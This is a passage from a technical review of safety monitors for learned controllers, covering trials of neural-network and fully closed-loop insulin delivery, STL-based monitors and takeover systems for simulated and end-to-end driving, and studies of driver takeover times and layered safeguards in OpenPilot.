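The best-known trial of a neural network as the dosing controller is a randomized crossover study by Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia. According to Medical Xpress' *Adding AI to artificial pancreas enhances efficiency, study finds* (2024), fifteen adults stayed at a hotel and used each of two experimental systems for 20 hours. One system used an established predictive algorithm. The other used the neural network and achieved almost the same time in range with far less computation.

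The researchers were testing whether a fast copy of an existing algorithm was safe and practical, so the trial provides little evidence on whether a network can find better doses. *Adaptive Motif-Based Control (AMBC)* (2023), the trial's protocol, describes the network as a new implementation of that algorithm. Kovatchev told Medical Xpress that such a network could also learn from the person wearing it, but this was a hope for future versions. With only 15 people and 20 hours per system, the trial was unlikely to reveal rare errors.

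Pryor and colleagues then tested a smaller network, AIDANET, in *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). It took up 11 Kb of storage, compared with about 3,500 Kb for the previous version. Six adults used it for a week at home and spent another week on their usual treatment, a commercial hybrid system. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* reports that, in a later check, 99 percent of the network's doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units. For the patient in the earlier examples, a difference of that size would change glucose by little more than 1 mg/dL.

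Al-Dhaleai and colleagues report that time in range was 66.4 percent with AIDANET and 63.3 percent with usual treatment. The trial's six participants are too few to show that a difference of three percentage points is real. During the AIDANET week, participants spent 67.7 percent of the time in range when they didn't announce meals and 70.5 percent with a simplified bolus, so a little information from the patient may have helped even with this system.

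### Systems that adjust their own settings

The iLet bionic pancreas revises its own parameters, unlike the controllers tested in these two trials. To set it up, the user enters only their body weight, and the system then works out doses without preset carbohydrate ratios or later adjustments by a clinician. At meals, the user chooses "less", "usual for me" or "more" instead of counting carbohydrates.

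In the main trial of the bionic pancreas, people aged 6 to 79 used either the device or their existing treatment. *Closed-loop systems* reports that time in range was 65 percent with the bionic pancreas and 54 percent in the control group, a difference of more than two and a half hours a day. *Nutrition therapy in the era of automated insulin delivery* reports that HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months) fell from 7.9 to 7.3 percent in the 219 people who used the device. In the 165 children and adolescents, time in range rose by 10 percentage points over 13 weeks compared with standard care.

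The control group included people who used injections or ordinary pumps, so some of this benefit probably came from automation that a non-adaptive system would also provide. To isolate the effect of adaptation, a trial would have to compare the device with the same algorithm running on fixed settings. The trial does show that a system can improve glucose control without anyone tuning it by hand, which could be especially useful where specialists are scarce. Patients still had to announce every meal and judge whether it was larger than usual, and average time in range remained below the 70 percent target.

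*Outpatient Randomized Crossover Comparison of Zone Model Predictive Control Automated Insulin Delivery* (2022) tested another form of adaptation, in which software used each week's data to adjust the system. It compared the whole system with a sensor and a pump that didn't automate insulin delivery, so it also can't separate the effects of adaptation from those of automation. The paper concludes that the adaptation needs further refinement, and suggests that people whose glucose control differs from that of the trial's participants may benefit more from it.

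### Trials without meal announcements

Several recent trials removed meal announcements altogether. The largest described here is CLOSE IT, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026). Seventy-three adults spent 12 weeks getting used to an open-source system with meal announcements. The researchers then randomly assigned half of them to stop announcing meals for another 12 weeks.

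Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a smaller trial of Medtronic's new Vivera algorithm, in which 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing meals when they liked. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* covers a crossover trial in 24 adolescents whose HbA1c was above target. They used CamAPS HX and their ordinary pump with a glucose sensor for eight weeks each. *Fully closed-loop systems* reviews a residential camp study in which 16 adolescents tried three ways of handling meals for three days each.

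| Trial | Time in range without announcements | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT | 66% | 69% in the group that kept announcing |
| Vivera | 73.8% | 82.3% with every meal announced, 76.7% with announcements at will |
| CamAPS HX, adolescents | 45% | 32% with an ordinary pump and sensor |
| Residential camp | 79.9 to 83.3% across all three methods | No notable difference between methods |

CLOSE IT met its goal of showing that stopping announcements was not much worse than continuing them, but the researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7 percentage points in time in range, according to the conference abstract *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*. After adjustment for earlier results, time in range was 2.2 points lower without announcements, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 1.7 points higher. HbA1c barely changed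 in either group. Thabit and colleagues cite an international consensus that a change of 5 points in time in range matters clinically, so the confidence interval still includes a clinically important loss.

In the Vivera trial, dropping announcements reduced time in range by 8.5 points, or about two hours a day. Participants already controlled their glucose well before the trial, spending about 83 percent of the time in range on Medtronic's current system. Time below 54 mg/dL stayed between 0.2 and 0.3 percent in every phase, so almost all of the lost time in range was spent with high glucose. Dropping announcements may therefore be a reasonable trade for someone who finds them exhausting, but Bellini notes that researchers have not yet tested how much each approach reduces the burden on patients.

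The adolescents who used CamAPS HX started with much less time in range. They gained 13 percentage points, or about three hours a day, but still spent more than half the time out of range. Thabit and colleagues report similar results in adults with poor control, whose time in range rose from 36.2 percent with a non-automated pump to 50.0 percent with automated delivery and no meal announcements. These two groups had the most to gain from automation, and their results suggest that the 66 to 83 percent time in range seen in the other trials may not apply to people who struggle with their current treatment.

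More information may not always make dosing safer. In the camp study, time below 54 mg/dL was 1.05 percent when the adolescents entered carbohydrate amounts and zero with the other two methods. The pump can't take back a large bolus given before a meal, whereas a system that waits for glucose to rise can stop sooner. With 16 people and three days per method, the difference could also be chance.

Software that learned when someone usually eats might avoid the delay without requiring an announcement. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues describe a crossover trial in which 35 adults tried a hybrid system, a system without announcements, and one that also tried to anticipate meals. The anticipation didn't significantly improve time in range after meals. This is only one trial, but it shows how difficult it is to get a useful dose from a forecast of behavior, because too little insulin in advance changes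 very little and too much is dangerous if the person skips the meal.

Patients in these trials still had a lot to do. According to *Fully closed-loop systems*, the open-source system used in CLOSE IT requires a working sensor and pump, a phone within Bluetooth range and a report from the user when insulin needs change suddenly. It also has more adjustable settings than any other system, ideally tuned by someone who understands both diabetes and the algorithm. Much of the work therefore moves from mealtimes to the initial setup. The algorithm responds to an unexpected rise in glucose with a series of small boluses and cuts basal insulin to compensate. It is not a neural network, so good results without meal announcements are possible without a learned controller.

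### What approval covers, and what a monitor can miss

As of January 2026, no manufacturer had regulatory clearance for use without meal announcements, according to *Fully closed-loop systems*. Medtronic states that the 780G's labeling requires users to announce meals, and that deliberately skipping boluses is an unapproved use. A patient who stops announcing meals is therefore using the pump outside its approved conditions, even if it continues to work normally.

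People were using open-source systems long before any regulator had reviewed them. The Hospitalist reports that in 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned against devices and algorithms it had not approved. The FDA has since cleared Tidepool Loop, an algorithm from the open-source community. Manufacturers are now seeking approval for systems that don't require users to announce meals. MedTech Dive reports that Medtronic has begun a pivotal trial of Vivera, Tandem plans to file with the FDA in 2027, and Insulet hopes to launch its system in 2028.

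Current commercial systems also limit how long automation can continue when something seems wrong. Some switch to a limited or manual mode that requires user action, or require a sensor calibration when glucose stays high. This is sensible if the sensor or pump has failed, but if the cause is a missed bolus, the system returns control to the person who missed it.

Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports on a new consensus framework for fully automated systems. Such a system must work without requiring users to announce meals or activity, and must limit time with glucose below 54 mg/dL to less than 1 percent. The lowest class must also keep glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL more than half the time, roughly equivalent to 70 percent of the time between 70 and 180. The higher classes require 70 and 90 percent in the narrower range. Trials must include representative participants and measure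 quality of life, so that a manufacturer can't qualify by testing only very committed people on low-carbohydrate diets.

Like the existing clinical target, these limits allow some time out of range, so a system can meet them and still violate "always below 180" every day. Conversely, a system could satisfy Dong and colleagues' monitor for most of the day and miss even the lowest class because glucose settles at 160.

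The top class has an optional exercise test, in which the person exercises moderately for 30 minutes and glucose must not fall below 54 mg/dL. The test starts with glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL and at least two hours after any carbohydrate, which limits the insulin on board. These conditions make results comparable but exclude the more dangerous case of a run soon after a meal bolus. Isaacs adds that neural-network systems have reached phase 3 trials, but it is uncertain how quickly they adapt when activity changes from day to day.

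Even a system that handles meals and exercise well depends on the insulin reaching the body. In Thabit and colleagues' trial, one participant's infusion set became blocked, although all participants had inserted a new cannula (the small tube under the skin) that morning. The participant's glucose stayed high, and ketones, acids that build up when the body lacks insulin, appeared in the blood. The problem resolved within two hours of replacing the infusion set, and the participant also needed a correction dose of 1.5 units of insulin.

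A monitor that checks only the controller's commands could miss this failure, because the commands may be reasonable. Zhou and colleagues' monitor estimates insulin on board from past pump commands, so it would count insulin that never reached the patient. A rule triggered by high glucose with little insulin on board might then fail to trigger. GlucOS compares the observed change in glucose with the predicted change and stops the pump when glucose falls too fast. A similar check for glucose that fails to fall could reveal a blockage, but it would have to distinguish a blocked tube from a meal the patient did not announce.

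## Adapting throttle and brake in simulated car following

Dong and colleagues also apply their monitor to a simulated car that follows another on a straight road. The controller's goal is to smooth the car's acceleration, and the requirement is:

G[0,∞) (acceleration > −6 and acceleration < 6)

Acceleration is in meters per second squared (m/s²), and 6 is about six-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity. The formula therefore rules out hard braking and sharp acceleration, but it has no variable for the lead vehicle. A car that never braked would satisfy the lower limit until it hit the lead vehicle. Zhou and colleagues' driving rules, by contrast, are based on the gap between the two vehicles.

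A CARLA program drives the car, either cautiously or aggressively. Dong and colleagues trained a separate network for each driving style on data from 750 simulated runs. The network receives three seconds of measurements, including speed, acceleration, pedal positions and the distance to the lead vehicle, and forecasts acceleration for the next two seconds. The software calculates the predicted range as in the insulin study.

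### From a predicted range to a pedal position

Every tenth of a second, the driver program proposes a throttle setting and a brake setting, and the adaptive controller may change both. It first calculates an adjustment:

δ = 1 / |ρ − 3|

Here ρ is the lower bound of the robustness interval, and −3 is a fixed correction. The controller then applies one of five rules, in which "average" means the average pedal setting over the past half second:

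| Situation | Brake | Throttle |
|---|---|---|
| ρ above −3 | As proposed, up to 0.6 | As proposed, up to 0.6 |
| Hard braking predicted | (1 + δ) × average, up to 0.6 | 0 |
| Sharp acceleration predicted | 0 | (1 + δ) × average, up to 0.6 |
| Both predicted | (1 − δ) × average, up to 0.6 | 0 |
| Speed below 5, whatever the forecast | 0 | (1 − δ) × average, between 0 and 0.6 |

Suppose the predicted acceleration ranges from −10 to +2 m/s². The worst case is 4 m/s² below the limit of −6, so ρ is −4 and δ is 1/7. If the average brake setting was 0.40, the controller sets the brake to 0.40 × (1 + 1/7), or about 0.46, and the throttle to zero. Even if the driver program had just requested a brake setting of 0.90, the controller would raise the brake only slightly above its average.

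Because the pedal adjustments start only when ρ reaches −3, the predicted range can extend almost to −9 or +9 while the controller only caps the pedals. The adjustment is one-sixth when ρ is −3 but one-thirteenth when ρ is −10, so a worse forecast produces a smaller change from the recent average, even though Dong and colleagues say the formula takes the degree of violation into account.

A wider forecast can also reverse the direction of the change. If the range in the example ran from −10 to +7, it would violate both limits, and the brake setting would fall to 0.34 instead of rising to 0.46. Another weakness of the rule for sharp acceleration is that it releases the brake even if the driver program is commanding braking.

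### Earlier warnings and fewer harsh movements

The first experiment compared the monitor with one that checked only the mean forecast:

| Driver program | Warning, mean only (seconds) | Warning, full range (seconds) | F1, mean only | F1, full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.13 | 1.70 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Aggressive | 0.45 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 0.90 |

These warnings are long for this forecast, which allows at most two seconds. They are also easy to obtain. More than 82 percent of the five-second segments in the data contain a violation, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would be right most of the time. It would score zero on F1, however, because the score again counts staying within the limits as the positive result. The scores of 0.87 and 0.90 are therefore good evidence that the full-range monitor recognizes most of the periods that stay within the limits.

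The baseline's low scores are harder to explain. If the test data had the same share of violations, a monitor that never raised an alarm would score about 0.30, twice the baseline's score for the cautious driver. As in the insulin study, the baseline must pass every segment that the full-range monitor passes, so given the full-range monitor's score of 0.87, the baseline should have scored at least 0.22. Either the test data had a different mix of segments or the scoring differed from the published description, so the size of the improvement in F1 is uncertain.

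Dong and colleagues then let the controller act on the warnings in 120 new runs for each driver program. The hazard counts are averages, apparently per run:

| Measure | Cautious, original | Cautious, adaptive | Aggressive, original | Aggressive, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp accelerations | 1.26 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Hard braking | 3.62 | 0.41 | 3.47 | 0.49 |
| **All hazards** | **4.88** | **0.51** | **4.18** | **0.52** |
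| Following distance (m) | 14.52 | 19.98 | 12.62 | 20.33 |
| Speed (m/s) | 4.46 | 4.40 | 4.67 | 4.36 |

Hazards fell by about 90 percent for the cautious driver and 88 percent for the aggressive one. The cars also kept a longer following distance, with little loss of speed. These effects are much larger than those in the insulin study, although Dong and colleagues give no significance tests for them.

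They describe the result as safer car following. The longer average distance supports this, but there could still have been a few very close approaches, and they report neither the smallest gap nor the number of collisions. A collision also produces a large deceleration, so some of the remaining "hard braking" could be crashes. The experiment does establish a smoother ride at roughly the speed of a bicycle, about 16 kilometers per hour.

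### The monitor or the pedal caps

The 0.6 cap on each pedal applies whatever the monitor predicts, and it might explain much of the improvement. If full braking slows a car at 9 m/s² and deceleration is proportional to the brake setting, a setting of 0.6 gives 5.4 m/s², which is within the limit. The relation in CARLA is probably less simple, and some violations remained, but a fixed cap could have prevented many of the others without a neural network.

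The rule for low speeds is another possible explanation. Dong and colleagues set its threshold to 5 without giving a unit. If the unit is meters per second, like the other speeds they report, the average car was below the threshold. The printed rules would then have kept the brake at zero for much of each run, preventing hard braking regardless of the forecast. If the unit is kilometers per hour, the rule applies only when the car is nearly stationary.

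The adaptive controller also made the results for the two driver programs almost identical. The aggressive program originally followed about two meters closer than the cautious one. With the controller, both had about half a hazard per run, a following distance of about 20 meters and a speed of about 4.4 meters per second. This would make sense if the controller's fixed limits determined most of the driving, but a good monitor could also make different drivers behave alike.

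Dong and colleagues do not report three simulations that would help to separate these explanations: one with only the caps, one with the caps and the same rules applied to the mean forecast, and one with the predicted range but no caps.

The low-speed rule probably also differs from the code that produced the results. Its stated purpose is to keep the car from going too slowly, but it never raises the throttle above its recent average. A stationary car with no recent throttle would therefore never start, yet the simulated cars clearly moved. A calm forecast of −3 to +3 m/s² also gives ρ = 3, which makes the formula divide by zero, and for any ρ between 2 and 4 the rule sets the throttle to zero.

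### When the car needs to brake hard

If the vehicle ahead stops suddenly, hard braking is the safe response, but the requirement forbids it. With the figures above, a car traveling at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour) needs about 22 meters to stop with full braking and 37 meters with the brake capped at 0.6. If the obstacle is 30 meters away, the cap turns a safe stop into a collision at about 31 kilometers per hour. At the average speed in the simulation, the cap would add only 0.7 meters to the stopping distance, so the danger could easily go unnoticed in these runs.

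The adjustment rule could be worse than the cap. When the monitor predicts hard braking, the rule sets the brake to a multiple of its recent average. If the car has not been braking, that average is zero, and multiplying it by 1 + 1/7 still gives zero, so the rule would keep the brake released when an emergency stop is forecast. If the average were 0.10 and the monitor kept predicting the same violation, the brake would take about four seconds to reach 0.6. This assumes that the average covers the settings the car actually used. If it covers the driver program's requests instead, the brake would respond faster but still lag.

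A safer design would add a requirement on the gap or the time to collision that overrides the smoothness requirement when the two conflict. Dong and colleagues list priorities between requirements as future work, though their insulin controller already sets a simple priority by checking for low glucose before high glucose. In a real car, the cap would also have to exempt automatic emergency braking.

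### Repairing a plan that would break a traffic law

An earlier system does give emergency stops priority. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, add a monitor to Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's open-source software for driverless cars. The requirements are Chinese traffic laws written in a language based on STL. In simplified form, part of the rule for red lights is:

G((light is red) and (distance to stop line < 2) and (not turning right) ⇒ F[0,3] (speed < 0.5))

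REDriver checks the path that Apollo plans to drive, together with Apollo's predictions for other road users and traffic lights. It works with one predicted future instead of a range. To allow for errors in that prediction, it intervenes whenever the robustness degree falls to a threshold θ or below, even if the plan is still lawful. It then repairs the plan:

1. It finds the first moment when the robustness degree reaches the threshold.
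2. It calculates how much a small change in each variable, such as speed or position, would improve the robustness degree.
3. It changes the variable with the largest effect, and halves the change repeatedly if it makes the result worse.

The second step needs derivatives, but the minimum in an "always" formula has no derivative where two moments tie for the worst. Sun and colleagues replace it with a smooth approximation:

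min(x₁, …, xₙ) ≈ −(1/10) ln(e^(−10x₁) + … + e^(−10xₙ))

In one example, the car must stay above a speed of 5, and its planned speeds are 7.01, 6.13, 5.44 and 5.09, which leave margins of 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09. The derivative for the last speed is 0.97, and the other three derivatives sum to 0.03, so the repair mainly changes the speed at the moment closest to a violation.

In another example, a car is approaching a light that is about to turn red. Its robustness degree six seconds ahead is 6.15, below the threshold of 10. The derivative for the distance to the stop line is 0.5, so REDriver moves the planned position back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 meters. The robustness degree rises to 13.85 rather than 10 because the move also increases the distance to the junction, which has its own term in the formula. REDriver changes only that one point in the plan. It does not model how position,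 speed and acceleration depend on each other, and leaves Apollo to turn the altered plan into pedal and steering commands.

Sun and colleagues tested the traffic-light law in three scenarios known to make Apollo violate it. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied:

| Scenario | Apollo alone | θ = 0 | Best θ | θ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 24 |
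| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 39 |

The best thresholds were between 0.6 and 0.9. Many lawful plans have a robustness degree of 1, so a higher threshold makes the software change plans that need no repair. Too much caution can therefore cause violations: at the single-direction junction, raising the threshold θ from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of altered plans from 3.6 to 42.6 percent, and the number of compliant runs fell from 96 to 35. The best results are somewhat optimistic because they come from the same runs used to identify the best threshold.

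At the first two junctions, most of the improvement came from getting Apollo to proceed through green lights, where it had been stopping despite having room to pass. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes triggered Apollo's stop command, which overrides the planned path to prevent a crash. In those cases, REDriver's repairs had no effect, which reduced the measured benefit but left emergency braking intact. The checks took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average. The results measure compliance with the law and, like those of Dong and colleagues, don't include collisions.

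### Taking over from an end-to-end driving model

REDriver relies on Apollo's separate modules for perception, planning and control. Many newer systems are end-to-end models, in which one network turns camera images and route information into a planned path. A monitor for such a model needs its own description of the road, such as a scene graph, which represents road users and lanes as points and their spatial relations as links. *STADA* (2026) describes rules that combine these graphs with temporal logic. For example, a rule can require a car to stop at a stop sign, wait, and proceed when the way is clear.

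Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Argus*, build a separate picture of the surroundings from the cameras. Their system works as follows:

1. It predicts the positions of the car and other road users over the next three seconds. It gradually enlarges the space around each vehicle to allow for prediction errors, up to twice the original size for other vehicles.
2. It flags a collision hazard if two of these spaces overlap, unless the expected moment of impact is getting later. It also checks for ignored stop signals and for a car that is stuck.
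3. When enough recent checks have flagged a hazard, a rule-based driver takes over, with a new path around any obstacles.
4. The original model resumes control only after an unbroken series of clear checks.

Wang and colleagues tested three driving models on 220 routes in CARLA, and this time they counted collisions:

| Driving model | Collisions per km, alone | Collisions per km, with Argus | Emergency-braking success, alone (%) | Emergency-braking success, with Argus (%) |
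|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 8.23 | 4.31 | 20.0 | 45.0 |
| UniAD | 10.66 | 4.90 | 20.0 | 65.0 |
| VAD | 10.67 | 5.16 | 25.4 | 63.3 |

Collisions fell by roughly half, to four or five per kilometer, which is still very poor driving even on routes full of deliberately difficult events. Using the simulator's exact positions for everything nearby lowered the rate only slightly, to between 3.9 and 4.2 per kilometer. Wang and colleagues prove that the rule-based driver never runs into a vehicle ahead of it if perception and the models of motion are accurate. Exact positions satisfy only the first assumption, since the monitor must still predict how other road users will move.

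The rule-based driver also brakes very differently from Dong and colleagues' controller. Its speed formula uses a braking deceleration of 20 m/s², more than three times their limit and more than ordinary tires can provide. Under their requirement, many of the rule-based driver's rescues would count as hazards.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) checks each path from an existing driving model against fixed rules. If none passes, a general-purpose vision-language model selects a maneuver, such as braking, steering around an obstacle or reversing, whose path must pass the same rules. Most of the improvement came from avoiding collisions, but some runs ended with the car stopped because the software found no acceptable path. Comfort scores fell because the system prioritized progress and safety over smoothness in recovery maneuvers.

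A monitor can also correct the driving model's path, which is a smaller intervention than taking over from the model. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) describes software that estimates whether the car could still recover from its present state and adjusts its speed and steering path when needed. In a hazardous scenario from recorded driving, the software intervened three times and then let the original model finish the route. One scenario is little evidence of how reliably the software works.

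### Comparing a plan with its stated reason

Some recent driving models produce a short explanation with each planned path, such as "slow down for the red traffic light". *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tests whether a monitor can use this explanation as a requirement for the path. Unlike the method of Dong and colleagues, this one doesn't require anyone to write a formula in advance, because the model supplies a new requirement with every plan.

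That requirement is useful only if the explanation is sound. The researchers collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open driving model from Nvidia, and judged each explanation by hand. A third were unreliable, usually because they described something that was not in the scene, such as a car ahead that was actually in the next lane. Explanations for staying in lane were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, but explanations for changing lanes were reliable in only 16 of 42.

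Among the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. The researchers then tested automatic ways of finding the mismatches. One translated both the explanation and the path into a fixed list of actions and compared them. The others used an AI model as a judge, giving it the path's coordinates and speeds either alone or with the car's position relative to its lane.

The lane position matters because roads curve. In one case, the explanation was to move left around a trash bin, but the path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's original heading. This looked like a mismatch until the monitor accounted for the road's bend to the right. Relative to the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left of center.

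| Evidence and judge | Mismatches found (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | 9 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 | not measured |
| Lane position, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 | not measured |
| Lane position, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 | 3.75 s |
| Lane position, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 | 30.5 s |
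| Lane position, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 | 0.10 s |

Alpamayo makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Of the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, only Jev could nearly keep up, and it gave the most false alarms. DeepSeek took nearly four seconds per check, so it could check about one plan in 38. A monitor may not have to check every plan, since successive plans overlap, but DeepSeek's delay is too long for most emergencies.

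Most mismatched paths were still safe. Seven of the 26 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched. The most accurate monitor flagged all seven, but it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, so only 28 percent of its alarms involved an unsafe path. A simple two-second headway check did worse, flagging 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 safe ones.

The monitor does not protect against a bad explanation that the car follows faithfully. Eight of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set came with unreliable explanations, and the researchers excluded these from the monitor test. A working system would need to detect such explanations automatically.

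Yu and colleagues also tried waiting for two mismatches in a row before raising an alarm. With Qwen as the judge, the share of alarms that were correct rose from 58 to 88 percent, but the share of mismatches found fell from 88 to 60 percent. The better setting depends on what an alarm triggers. A false alarm does little harm if the software only saves the plan for later review, but it could be dangerous if it makes the car brake in traffic. All these tests used recorded plans, and no alarm changed how the car drove.

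## What drivers do, and what road evidence shows

The monitor in Dong and colleagues' driving simulation gave 1.5 to 1.7 seconds' warning of a hazard. Their controller sets the pedals every tenth of a second, so it can make at least 15 adjustments in that time, while a driver may not make any. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*. A driver who took that long to respond to the warning would start braking about a second too late. At 100 kilometers per hour, a car travels 69 meters in 2.5 seconds.

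### How long drivers take to respond

Drivers' reaction times vary too much for one average to describe them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on how drivers take back control. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10 percent. In one analysis it cites, of 520 takeover cases from the literature, the mean was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In another, of 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Those takeovers happened in real cars instead of simulators, and the drivers were probably trained testers who expected to take over.

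An experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the review also cites, separates some of the causes. The table gives mean takeover times in seconds:

| Drivers | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task | 2.58 | 3.32 | 3.52 |
| Younger, phone conversation | 2.76 | 3.70 | 3.66 |
| Older, no other task | 2.41 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Older, phone conversation | 2.62 | 3.25 | 3.56 |

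Traffic affected response times more than age or the phone conversation did, perhaps because drivers in heavier traffic had more to look at before they could act safely. Response times also varied widely within each group. For younger drivers in light traffic with no other task, the standard deviation was 0.97 seconds. If their times followed a bell curve, only about 13 percent would respond within 1.5 seconds. Real distributions have a long tail of slow responses, so a system designed for the average driver leaves some people far too little time.

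Drivers also tend to take over more slowly when they have more time. In one study in the review, the mean takeover time was 2.07 seconds when drivers had 3 seconds before the car reached its limit, and 3.47 seconds when they had 11. Much of the research gives drivers 7 seconds, but some studies found this too short for them to understand the situation. Liang and colleagues used the time limits recommended in different studies to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds, plus a further 6 seconds to steady the car and complete the maneuver. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may treat it as a false alarm and ignore it.

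A monitor like Dong and colleagues' can't give that much notice, because its forecast ends after 2 seconds. Extending the forecast to nearly 9 seconds would probably greatly widen the predicted range, since other drivers can do many things in that time. A wider range causes more false alarms.

The review concerns Level 3 automation, where the driver may do something else until the car prompts them to take over. A Level 2 driver should already be watching and might respond faster. But a Level 2 system may fail without alerting the driver, and takeover time doesn't include the time a driver needs to notice the failure.

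### Layers of protection when the car's perception is wrong

If drivers are often too slow, other safeguards are needed. Chen and colleagues tested several of them on OpenPilot, the driver-assistance software that Zhou and colleagues also used. In their simulations, the software misjudged the distance to the vehicle ahead, the curvature it should follow to stay in its lane, or both. The car traveled at 80 kilometers per hour toward slower traffic in six situations, including a lead vehicle that stopped suddenly and another that cut in. Without safeguards, every simulation with such an error ended in an accident.

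The safeguards were:

- **Emergency braking.** The software divides the distance to the vehicle ahead by the closing speed to get the time to collision, and brakes harder as this falls. One version used the same faulty distance estimate as the rest of the system, and another had its own independent source of data.
- **Command limits.** A final check blocks any command to accelerate at more than 2 m/s² or brake at more than 3.5 m/s².
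- **A simulated driver.** The driver brakes hard 2.5 seconds after a collision warning or a visible problem, such as an unsafe gap or unexpected acceleration. If the car gets too close to a lane line, the driver steers back to the center after the same delay.
- **A learned method.** A recurrent neural network, trained on fault-free driving, predicts the normal pedal and steering commands. It takes control when its accumulated disagreement with OpenPilot passes a threshold.

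The table shows the percentage of accidents that each combination prevented:

| Safeguards | Wrong distance | Wrong curvature | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver only | 40.0 | 48.3 | 69.2 |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0 | 45.8 | 38.3 |
| Emergency braking only, shared data | 19.2 | 40.0 | 25.8 |
| Emergency braking only, independent data | 100 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| Driver, limits and braking, shared data | 50.8 | 47.3 | 50.0 |
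| Driver, limits and braking, independent data | 100 | 53.3 | 51.7 |
| Learned method only | 32.5 | 40.0 | 23.1 |

The clearest result is that independent data made emergency braking more effective. When the distance estimate was wrong, emergency braking prevented every accident if it had its own data, but it prevented fewer than one in five if it used the same estimate as the cruise control. Zhou and colleagues assume that the sensor readings are correct, so their monitors have the same weakness.

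The perfect score also depends on very cautious settings. The simulated system starts braking at 90 percent of full force when the time to collision falls below the car's speed divided by 3.8. At 80 kilometers per hour, it would start braking 131 meters from a stationary vehicle, although it would need only about 28 meters to stop if full braking slows the car at 9.8 m/s². Responding this early on a real road could cause a lot of unnecessary braking, which Chen and colleagues did not count.

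Steering errors were harder to correct. Emergency braking prevented about 40 percent of the accidents they caused by stopping the car before it left the lane. Reducing the driver's reaction time from 2.5 seconds to 1 second raised the share of accidents prevented by the driver alone from 48 to 78 percent for a wrong curvature, but only from 40 to 53 percent for a wrong distance. On a road with a quarter of the normal grip, as on ice, the driver, command limits and braking with shared data together prevented only 18 percent of the accidents caused by a wrong curvature.

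### When one safeguard interferes with another

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, when both estimates were wrong, the driver alone prevented 69.2 percent of accidents, but adding command limits and emergency braking reduced this to about 50 percent. They attribute the drop to emergency braking, which has the highest priority and overrides the driver. Most accidents in these runs were lane departures, where the driver's steering is more useful than braking.

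Their own results suggest another cause. Adding only the command limits had reduced the figure to 38.3 percent, and adding emergency braking then raised it. The limits may have weakened the driver's hard braking, although they have the lowest priority and should not have done so. The steering interventions don't identify the cause either. The driver steered in 32.5 percent of the runs when acting alone, 12.5 percent with independent emergency braking, and 72.5 percent with braking that shared the faulty data. Chen and colleagues did not test the command limits on their own, which would have been a useful check.

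One design to try would give emergency braking priority over the pedals but leave the steering to the driver. The command limits should apply only to the software, because braking at 3.5 m/s² is too gentle for an emergency. At that rate, a car traveling at 80 kilometers per hour needs 71 meters to stop.

When the distance was wrong, the learned method prevented nearly all forward collisions, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 65.8 percent of runs. This happened even though the method had correct sensor data, which OpenPilot lacked. The network was a basic one that Chen and colleagues built for comparison, so a better-trained one might do much better.

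OpenPilot also had accidents without any perception errors. It crashed in 10 of 20 runs when the vehicle ahead stopped suddenly. The figures for driver intervention come from a simulated driver, which is more reliable than a real one because it notices every warning and always responds after the set delay.

### Predicting what a particular driver will do

A car could choose its response better if it could tell how well the driver was coping. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026; not the REDriver team) describes a driver model that changes during the takeover. The model uses reinforcement learning to imitate a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to objects that are approaching quickly, and acts after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

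For a vehicle at distance r, the typical error in judging distance is:

σ(r) = min(√(σ₀² + (kr)²), σ_max)

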